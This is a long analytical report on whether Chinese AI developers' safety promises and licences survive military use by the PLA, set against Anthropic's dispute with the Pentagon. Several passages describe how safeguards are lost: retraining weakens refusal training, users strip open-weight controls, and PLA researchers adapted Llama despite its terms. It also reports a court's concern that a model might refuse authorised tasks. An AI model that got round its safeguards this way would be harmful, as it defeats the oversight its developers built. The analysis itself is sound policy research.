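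China has been less willing to sign the documents from international summits on military AI. It endorsed the general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed blueprint in Seoul the following year. In February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration at the summit in A Coruña, Spain. None of these documents is legally binding. China may object less to the principles than to the process, which it does not control and in which American allies are prominent.

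On 11 March 2026, the defence ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that humans must have primacy in military uses of AI and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control (Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026)). He warned against giving AI too much influence over decisions about war and opposed using it to pursue absolute military superiority, according to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026).

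According to the Chinese text on Tencent's news site, Jiang was answering a question about American demands for unrestricted use of companies' AI and about American operations in Venezuela and Iran. The question gave Beijing a chance to look more responsible than Washington, so his answer may be a poor guide to what the PLA does. It is still a public commitment by the ministry, and foreign governments can remind Chinese officials of it.

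The commitment is hard to apply because Jiang's wording leaves the key terms undefined. The PLA is buying software to forecast unrest, propose courses of action and help commanders plan, all of which is meant to influence decisions. Jiang objected only to excessive influence, and it is unclear what the ministry would consider excessive. "Human control" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that someone can recall a swarm after launch.

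A lab could ask its naval customer to write Jiang's principle into the contract, for example by requiring an officer to confirm every target. The request would be politically safe because it would repeat the ministry's own position, but the navy would have no obvious legal duty to agree.

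## What safety promises have Chinese AI developers made?

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek have publicly promised to test their AI models and manage the risks. The promises are voluntary and neither mention nor exempt military customers, so a critic could hold a developer to the same standard for a naval model as for a bank's chatbot.

These promises are about how a developer builds and releases its models. Licence terms against military use and Unitree's pledge not to weaponise its robots instead restrict what customers may do.

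### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to safety commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The commitments, set out in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones.

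A company that signs promises to assess a model's risks before releasing it. It also promises to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how it will keep the risks below them. If it can't keep them below the thresholds, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

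Under the commitments, companies should define their thresholds for intolerable risk with input from "trusted actors", including their home government where appropriate, and should share with that government details that are too sensitive to publish. Zhipu's home government is China's, so if the PLA wanted a Zhipu model, the state that commands the PLA could also be advising Zhipu on which risks are intolerable. The commitments do not address this conflict of interest, which American companies also have with Washington.

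The thresholds should also fit international agreements that the home government has joined. This would support a threshold for help with biological weapons, which a treaty bans, but would do much less to limit software that helps a navy find submarines, because no treaty forbids it.

No outside body checks whether companies comply with the commitments, and there is no penalty for breaking them. By 7 February 2025, several more Chinese companies had signed, including MiniMax, a Shanghai developer. MLex (2025) reported that signatories were expected to share their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concluded that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

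### The AI Industry Alliance's commitments

In December 2024, more Chinese developers signed a domestic text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the Alliance's secretariat. The 17 first signatories include the six developers above, Huawei, SenseTime, ByteDance's cloud business and two state-owned telecoms groups. DeepSeek appears in the English copy as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name.

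iFlytek is on the list, but iFlytek Digital, its former subsidiary, is not, so iFlytek's signature doesn't clearly bind the company that sells to the PLA. Moonshot and Unitree are also missing from the first signatories.

The companies made six commitments:

- to appoint someone responsible for safety and build a system for managing risk;
- to have specialists attack their models in search of faults ("red-teaming") before a release or update;
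- to protect training data and users' data;
- to secure the hardware and software that their systems run on;
- to disclose their safety measures and their models' abilities and limits;
- to research the risks of newer uses, such as AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves.

AI Frontiers describes these commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones, but they lack the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below set thresholds. Each company chooses its own "realistic safety risk baselines", and the text does not require it to withhold a model that fails to meet them.

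Under the commitments, companies should also concentrate their testing of large models on industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The list does not include defence, so a company could follow it and still not discover the over-aggressive tactical advice that PLA researchers found in a DeepSeek model.

A revised version came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that includes Tsinghua University and CAICT. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, has the full text. The new version adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to prevent the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". It omits a 2024 passage about "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines), which was the closest the original came to addressing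 the risks of an armed robot. An editor may have removed the passage only to shorten the text, since the new wording on abuse is broad enough to cover many of the same risks.

Sources disagree on whether companies had to sign again. AI Frontiers writes that DeepSeek and others were conspicuously absent from this second round. An anonymous reader commented there that this was misleading because the new document was only a plan for future work, and added that DeepSeek and other companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the first commitments. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the published text has no list of signatories, and CAICT said it would work with the companies that had signed. DeepSeek's absence is therefore a poor reason to think it withdrew its earlier promise.

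CAICT plans to follow up on the commitments through disclosure and testing. It has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The Alliance has also organised separate commitments on AI agents, which 13 Chinese companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT can embarrass a company that does badly in a test, but the commitments give it no power to stop a release. Its parent ministry also promotes the industry and houses the arms-industry regulator, so CAICT seems an unlikely body to challenge a military project.

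### Two frameworks that companies did not sign

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. AI Frontiers describes it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of the most capable systems. The two organisations used the framework to analyse Chinese and foreign models, partly with testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

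The framework is a method that other developers are free to ignore, but it could still be useful for testing models used in military work. Anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, and the same tests should work on a version that an integrator has altered. That version would be hard to obtain, however, because neither the integrator nor the PLA has to provide it.

The government has its own document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and released version 2.0 in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that this version grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. A targeting aid for a whole fleet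 ought to rank high by those criteria, but the grade would not oblige the navy to do anything. The framework "is not a binding regulatory document" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), although it may show which technical standards will come next.

Version 2.0 gave more attention to open-source models and catastrophic risks than the first version. TC260 replaced it on 14 September 2026 with version 3.0, which it wrote with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version deals separately with agents and with AI in physical machines. It recommends that an agent have only the permissions it needs and that a person approve its high-risk actions. A naval planning tool that followed these recommendations would come close to the human control that the defence ministry's spokesperson called for in March.

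OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, says that version 3.0 of the framework lists "cognitive warfare" among the risks of AI. The PLA unit that wanted a multilingual library of fake videos was seeking a tool for such warfare. The framework is probably referring to foreign propaganda, since the commentary mentions the item alongside threats to China's ideological security.

### What the promises cover

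| Text | Mentions military use? | Applies to government customers? | Applies to open-weight releases? | Applies to models altered by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | No | Yes on a literal reading, for frontier models only | Not mentioned, but not excluded | Only as "foreseeable" misuse |
| Alliance commitments (December 2024) | No | Not mentioned, but not excluded | Yes: "appropriate safety measures" | Not mentioned |
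| Revised Alliance commitments (July 2025) | No, but covers abuse in "high-risk scenarios" | Not mentioned, but not excluded | Yes, in the same words | Perhaps, as abuse |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework (July 2025) | Not in AI Frontiers' account | Creates no duty for other developers | Testers can apply it to them | Testers can apply it if they get a copy |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2.0 in 2025, 3.0 in 2026) | Cognitive warfare, in 3.0 | Binds no customer or developer | Yes, as advice | Not clear from published accounts |

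The Seoul text most plausibly covers a government customer. Its signatories must consider the context in which they deploy a model, which plainly includes a naval headquarters. But it defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match the most advanced ones, which leaves out much of what the PLA buys. Small speech recognisers and sonar classifiers are not general-purpose, and an older language model may no longer be advanced enough.

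The Alliance's commitments are less clear about private sales. Companies must red-team a model before its "release or update". If the lab in Chengdu delivers a special version to one naval institute, it could argue that it has released nothing. A stricter reader would call the naval version an update of the public model, and nobody is responsible for deciding which reading is right.

The Alliance asks for "appropriate" measures for open-weight models without defining them, so a developer could reasonably think that testing the model and training it to refuse dangerous requests is enough. But users of an open-weight model can remove its safety controls and adapt it to particular tasks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), an article about Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

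The largest gap in the commitments is that they don't cover altered models, which leaves out most of the known military work on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek signed the commitments, but most of the integrators who install its models for the PLA did not. Shanxi 100 Trust, which won some of the largest contracts for this work, is not among the first signatories. If it retrained a DeepSeek model and made it less cautious, DeepSeek could truthfully say it had tested the version it released, and 100 Trust would have broken no promise of this kind.

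### Do the developers publish their tests?

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine models had results out by launch day. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* lists the nine developers. Seven of them, counting ByteDance through its cloud business, had signed the Alliance's commitments in 2024.

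The figure is so low partly because of how SemiAnalysis counted. It counted only specific results for a named model, such as how often the model produced harmful answers, and ignored general statements that a company had carried out tests. It also did not apply a flagship model's results to the smaller versions released alongside it, according to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, so a company that tests its main model carefully and then releases ten smaller ones would score badly. The review also includes models released before the commitments existed. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, and accepted that companies may have tested models privately.

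The Alliance's commitments require companies to test their models and to disclose their safety measures and the models' limits, but not to publish each test result. Private testing would satisfy much of this, so the review doesn't prove that DeepSeek or Alibaba broke its commitments. Zhipu and MiniMax promised more by signing the Seoul commitments, which include public transparency about how companies apply their thresholds.

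SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests for dangerous abilities in all three areas it checked: cyberattacks, biology and loss of human control. This finding is harder to explain by the counting method. Without such test results, outsiders could not tell whether a model had crossed a risk threshold, even if its developer had published that threshold.

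The companies describe their safety work mostly in general terms. DeepSeek says it assesses safety and red-teams its models throughout development, and advises users to limit what agents can do and to have a person approve important actions. Alibaba lists principles such as reliability and human oversight, and Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. These statements may describe real work, but a PLA officer could not learn from them how often a given model is wrong.

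Independent testers fill part of the gap. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that monitors risks in leading models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, several models had crossed a key threshold and the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, according to the group's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. These results cover models as their developers offer them to the public, so they are a fair guide to the model an integrator starts with but not to the finished system it delivers.

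### More caution in 2026

Developers have become more careful about releases in one area, hacking. In August 2026 Zhipu announced that its GLM-5.3 model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It then released them. The delay is in the spirit of the Seoul commitments, but outsiders do not know what result would have led Zhipu to withhold the weights permanently.

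Other companies have since gone further. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models before release, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, as The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* reported in November.

The safety commitments may not be the main reason. In October the commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Foreigners can download open-weight models, so a company that releases one with strong hacking abilities might soon be breaking export law. The government may also regulate open-weight models according to their risk, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* calls "tiered governance".

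An export ban would keep dangerous abilities from foreign users but not from the PLA. A developer could weaken the public version of its model and still sell the full version to customers in China. There is no public evidence that any Chinese developer has done this.

Alibaba has withheld the weights of its newest flagship model, so a PLA unit that wanted the model would have to get it from Alibaba or from someone with access. If Alibaba supplied it, the company would find it harder to argue that its promises about testing did not apply.

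### Do American promises cover the military?

Nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories were American, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed the same text as Zhipu, which neither mentions nor excludes military customers. The White House's earlier *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) limited its model-specific promises to models more powerful than the best each company already had. That test depends on what a model can do, regardless of who buys it, and would leave out an older model adapted for an army.

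American developers' safety frameworks also sort risks mainly by a model's abilities. If these companies restrict military customers, they usually do so in separate usage policies or contracts. Chinese frameworks are therefore typical of the industry in not mentioning military customers.

The gap between the two countries looks wider in what developers publish about safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, while few Chinese releases come with any safety results. But SemiAnalysis did not produce comparable figures for American companies, so its review can't be used to measure the difference.

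Open weights make terms of use hard to enforce for American developers as well as Chinese ones. When PLA researchers adapted Meta's Llama, Meta said they had violated its terms of use. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) noted that Meta had no way to enforce those terms against the PLA.

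## Do safety promises last when the military uses the technology?

A safety promise can fail in several ways. A developer can withdraw it, for example by leaving a restriction out of the licence for its next model. A user can bypass it while it is still in force, as PLA researchers did when they adapted Llama despite Meta's terms of use. It may never have applied to military use, as with testing commitments that don't cover a model once an integrator has altered it. Outsiders may also be unable to find out what became of a promise, because the evidence is in a secret contract or on a closed network.

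A developer is responsible for withdrawing a safety promise, but a user can bypass one that the developer meant to keep.

### Licences that barred military use

DeepSeek's first model licence, dated 23 October 2023, prohibited "military use in any way", one of eleven forbidden uses listed in an attachment (DeepSeek, 2023). The list applied to the model and to anything made from it, including new models trained to imitate its output. Anyone who passed on a copy, or ran it for others as an online service, had to include the same bans in their own agreement with the next user. A company that installed the model for a naval institute, for example, would have had to forbid military use in its contract.

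DeepSeek based this text on OpenRAIL, a type of licence that lets people use and change a model freely except for listed purposes. DeepSeek gave little prominence to the military ban. In its answers to developers' questions, it wrote that they could use the models for any lawful purpose without registering, and summarised the banned uses as illegal or hazardous activities. Developers had to open the attachment to learn that military use was banned.

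DeepSeek dropped the ban with R1, which it released on 20 January 2025 under the MIT License, a short, standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell copies "without restriction", provided they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek (2025) advertised the change as giving "clear open access". In its press release, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, the company said that non-standard licences can burden developers and that all its repositories would adopt the MIT License.

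DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under the older terms and switched to the MIT License only with an updated version on 24 March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025). A PLA team using the December version would have broken its licence, but a team using the March update would not. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, found the permissions in R1's licence unchanged in August 2026.

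Zhipu's licences changed in a similar way. *The GLM-130B License*, for an early model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, allowed only non-commercial research and forbade "any commercial, military, or illegal purposes". For a smaller model, ChatGLM-6B, the developers kept the military ban but eventually dropped the commercial one. They revised that licence in May and July 2023, according to the file history of THUDM's *chatglm-6b / MODEL_LICENSE* (2023).

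When Zhipu released GLM-4-9B in June 2024, *The glm-4-9b License* still forbade military use and required commercial users to register. In April 2025 the company, which now calls itself Z.ai abroad, announced new models in two sizes, all under the MIT License (*Z.ai Unveils New GLM Open-Source Models with World-Class Reasoning Performance*, 2025). In *GLM-4.5*, the software developer Simon Willison calls the older terms "janky" and notes that Zhipu used the MIT License again for its next generation of models. GLM-4-9B has kept its original licence, which bars the PLA from using it, but the MIT License allows the PLA to use its successors.

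Both companies therefore withdrew the promise for new models. There is no evidence that the military pressured them to do so, although the PLA's interest in DeepSeek became visible in tenders during the same year. The MIT License removed all eleven of DeepSeek's bans, including the one on exploiting children, which the armed forces would have had little reason to want removed. DeepSeek also owned the rights to its models, so it could have given the PLA private permission without changing the public terms.

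A commercial motive fits better, because companies already know the MIT License and can adopt a model that uses it without asking their lawyers to interpret an unfamiliar text. Zhipu changed its licence three months after R1 made DeepSeek famous, and the two were competing for the same developers. Zhipu may have been following DeepSeek, but this is a guess from the dates, since its announcement does not mention military use. It seems clear that neither company valued the ban enough to accept some inconvenience for it.

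The ban may not have achieved much. DeepSeek's licence sent disputes to the courts in Hangzhou, and Zhipu's sent them to a district court in Beijing. To enforce the ban, either company would have had to sue a military unit, or a supplier working for one, in a court that answers to the Party. Zhipu's licences also forbid users to harm national security, so a judge might have found it strange to enforce them against the navy. Neither company is known to have sued, though they may have complained in private.

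### Unitree's armed robot dogs

In October 2022 Unitree signed an open letter with five other robot makers, including the American company Boston Dynamics. They promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review, when possible, how customers planned to use the robots.

In May 2024, state television showed the rifle-carrying robot dogs in an exercise with Cambodian troops. Unitree said third parties had modified the dogs but did not dispute who made them. If Unitree is right, the PLA or one of its suppliers bypassed the company's pledge, and Unitree never withdrew it.

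The promise to review customers is harder for Unitree to defend. One university gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of its purchase, which is just the kind of warning sign Unitree had promised to look for. Unitree may never have seen the purchase documents if a dealer handled the sale. But PLA units have also asked for Unitree's robot dogs by name, so the company had reason to know that the military wanted them, even if it sold none to the military directly.

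A robot maker has some influence after a sale, because robots need spare parts, repairs and software updates. Unitree could refuse to service a machine that someone had armed, or question a dealer whose customers repeatedly appeared in military exercises. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has done either, because its sales records are private and the letter gave the other signatories no right to inspect them.

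### One model's path to a closed network

No public record traces a copy of a model all the way from its developer to a PLA unit, but licence texts and procurement documents make it possible to reconstruct the likely steps. Suppose a naval institute hires an integrator to install DeepSeek's R1 on a network with no internet connection. The table shows the state of each safeguard at each step.

| Safeguard | Release | Download | Retraining | Closed network |
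|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT terms, no ban on military use | Integrator must keep the copyright notice | No change | No change |
| Monitoring | Covers DeepSeek's own online service | At most a count of downloads | None | None by DeepSeek |
| Usage policy | Covers DeepSeek's own online service | Does not apply | Does not apply | Navy sets its own |
| Refusal training | In place | In place | May weaken or disappear | Whatever the integrator left |
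| Incident reporting | DeepSeek can hear from its own users | No duty to report | No duty to report | Reports go to the navy, perhaps to the integrator |

DeepSeek has the most control over a model before release, when it can still change the model or withhold the weights. It also runs R1 as an online service with a user agreement, where it could in principle notice unusual requests from a naval institute and close the account.

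Once the integrator downloads the weights, DeepSeek cannot see how it uses the model. The integrator does not have to register or state a purpose. It might not visit DeepSeek's page at all, because other users post copies of R1 elsewhere, as the MIT License allows. The user agreement for DeepSeek's online service does not cover downloaded weights.

Refusal training lasts longer than the other safeguards because it is part of the model. The developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it declines certain requests, and every exact copy does the same. But this may be of limited help in military use, because a chatbot's refusals mainly concern things the public should not get, such as instructions for making a weapon at home. A staff officer who asks where to position a patrol boat may never trigger a refusal.

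The integrator then retrains the model on naval documents so that it learns the navy's vocabulary and procedures. Retraining can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals because it changes the parameters that produce them, so the developer's test results no longer apply to the retrained model. The integrator could repeat the tests, and a careful customer might insist on it, but the MIT License requires neither.

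On the closed network, the model has no contact with its developer. Chinese commentators see this as an advantage of open-weight models in general. ChinaTalk quotes a column on the news site Guancha arguing that Anthropic accidentally advertised open-source AI when it accused Chinese labs of copying its models. Anthropic said it had traced requests to individual researchers, and the columnist concluded that a company that can watch its customers can also punish them. A naval institute would have the same reason to run its own copy.

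If the model gives an officer bad advice, the institute's staff may tell the integrator, whose contract may require it to fix the fault. DeepSeek would learn of the problem only if someone told it or published a paper, as the artillery academy's researchers did. Even then, DeepSeek could not correct the navy's copy and could only fix the next version, which the navy might not install.

Under the older licence, the integrator would have been in breach from the start, but DeepSeek probably would not have known. The licence reserved DeepSeek's right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", yet the company has no way to reach a model on an isolated network.

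R1's usage policy never applied to the downloaded copy. Retraining may have removed the model's refusals, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone tested the naval version.

### What happened when Anthropic refused

A developer has more say over how its technology is used if the military needs a contract with it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented example, although it took place under the US legal system rather than China's.

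Anthropic makes Claude, a closed model that customers cannot download. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and became the first AI lab to have its models used in work on classified networks, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. Its terms for government customers limited how they could use Claude. From September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses".

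In a court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it had agreed during negotiations with the Pentagon to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It also wanted the contract to prohibit bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, which US law permits, but the Pentagon refused. Anthropic complained that the compromise wording it received would have let officials ignore the safeguards at will.

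On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally demanded that Anthropic remove the remaining limits. He threatened to end the contract, declare the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over private industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience" agree. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepted that operational decisions belong to the military, and argued that Anthropic's exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also said current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

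Three days later President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, barring defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The label had traditionally applied to companies linked to foreign adversaries.

The Internet Governance Project writes that the Pentagon still used Claude in the attack on Iran on 28 February, less than a day after Trump's announcement. The public record does not show whether that use stayed within Anthropic's two limits. Meanwhile, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which gave the Pentagon another supplier.

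In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of the designations. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, but Lin's ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

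The Washington judges were interpreting a different law and did not dispute Lin's conclusions. In their view, the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and contractually authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar it from the rest of the government. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law did not allow the government to blacklist a contractor for enforcing its restrictions openly and honestly.

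On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the full court if necessary. The government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive three times since 2018.

Anthropic withdrew most of its restrictions but kept two, and lost its Pentagon business as a result. It could keep those two because it controlled access to Claude, it could refuse in public, and a court was willing to rule against the government. DeepSeek gave up control of R1 by publishing the weights. A Chinese company with a closed model would still control access to it, but could hardly count on being able to refuse in public or on a court ruling against the government.

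### How Chinese commentators saw the dispute

Many Chinese commentators treated Anthropic's defeat as inevitable. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) surveys articles from social media and from official and semi-official outlets, several of which argue that a company may decide whether to join a defence programme but cannot dictate how an army uses the technology. TMTPost, a Chinese business and technology site quoted by ChinaTalk, wrote that artificial general intelligence had never had a "neutral zone".

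ChinaTalk reports a widespread view that China settled this question years ago and that its AI companies never pretended they could set limits for the military. A user of a Taiwanese online forum asked whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare to tell the PLA which uses were allowed. DeepSeek and Zhipu did set limits on military use on paper, in their early licences, which is a small counterexample. But neither is known to have told a PLA unit to stop.

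These comments are better evidence of opinion than of what happens inside Chinese companies. They were about an American dispute that Chinese outlets had reasons to enjoy, because Anthropic had lobbied for restrictions on China and had just accused three Chinese labs of copying its models. Some of the arguments were also weak. A few commentators cited Anthropic's decision in February to relax a promise to pause training at certain danger thresholds as proof that the state always defeats corporate ethics. That promise concerned how Anthropic develops models, so relaxing it is weak evidence about the company's terms for military customers.

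What is known of PLA procurement fits the idea that a company may decline military work but cannot set conditions on it. A supplier can ignore a tender, but there is no public example of a Chinese lab winning a PLA contract and then limiting how the buyer uses the product. Such limits could exist in contracts that outsiders cannot read.

Not all the commentary favoured the state. *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, a China Daily article (Yang, 2026), quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who said that punishing companies for their safeguards teaches them to put contracts before constraints and moves the risk to the battlefield. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University warned that forced militarisation could make security reviews "purely cosmetic". Both arguments would apply equally to a Chinese lab under pressure from the PLA, but the scholars were criticising Washington,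 so their publication in a state newspaper is weak evidence that Beijing would tolerate a refusal at home.

Some Taiwanese analysts drew the opposite lesson from the dispute. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, at a defence institute in Taiwan, argued that corporate principles restrain only democracies, and that American companies' refusals could leave China with an overwhelming advantage in autonomous weapons. His argument depends on Chinese developers facing no restraint at all. They probably face some, because they have customers and reputations to protect, and their own military worries about models that make mistakes.

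### Why promises might last in China

Chinese developers that sell abroad have a reason to avoid ties to the PLA, as Alibaba's lawsuit over the Pentagon's list suggests. If Unitree openly armed its robots, it would find them harder to sell to foreign universities. A company that has told foreigners it does no military work also creates evidence against itself if it later accepts such work.

But a company can protect its foreign business by only appearing uninvolved. It can leave military sales to an integrator or a separate firm, which may be how iFlytek Digital came to have new owners. The wish to attract users abroad may also have helped end the one promise that applied directly to the PLA. Developers around the world like the MIT License because it has so few conditions, and DeepSeek and Zhipu dropped their ban on military use when they adopted it. Zhipu had been on the US Entity List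 for three months by then, so it had less to lose in the American market than a company still trying to stay off such lists.

A lab could keep its promise by quietly avoiding military work, without anyone hearing of it. No PLA contract with DeepSeek itself is known, which could mean that the company avoids such work, that the PLA gets everything it needs from integrators, or that any contract is secret. A lab that refuses quietly also cannot get credit for refusing or encourage others to do the same.

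The PLA's need for reliable models may offer the best support for some safety promises. Some of its researchers doubt DeepSeek's reliability and want more testing. Jiang similarly argues that, for American forces, even powerful models cannot guarantee reliability in real battlefield conditions. A naval institute that shared these worries would want to see the developer's test results and might pay for more tests. It might also want a way to report faults to DeepSeek, since the model's developers are the most likely to understand them.

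The Internet Governance Project thinks Anthropic faced a paradox, because the qualities that made Claude safer for civilians also made it more attractive to the military. This suggests that safety work can last after a model is sold to the military if it makes the model more accurate, more predictable or better at protecting data.

The PLA has good reasons to want a developer to keep its promises about testing, but few to respect a promise about what the model may be used for. Katsas and his colleague accepted that the restrictions built into Claude could make it unreliable for military operations. A PLA commander would probably agree, since a model that refused an order in battle would look broken to him even if its developer had carefully trained it to refuse.
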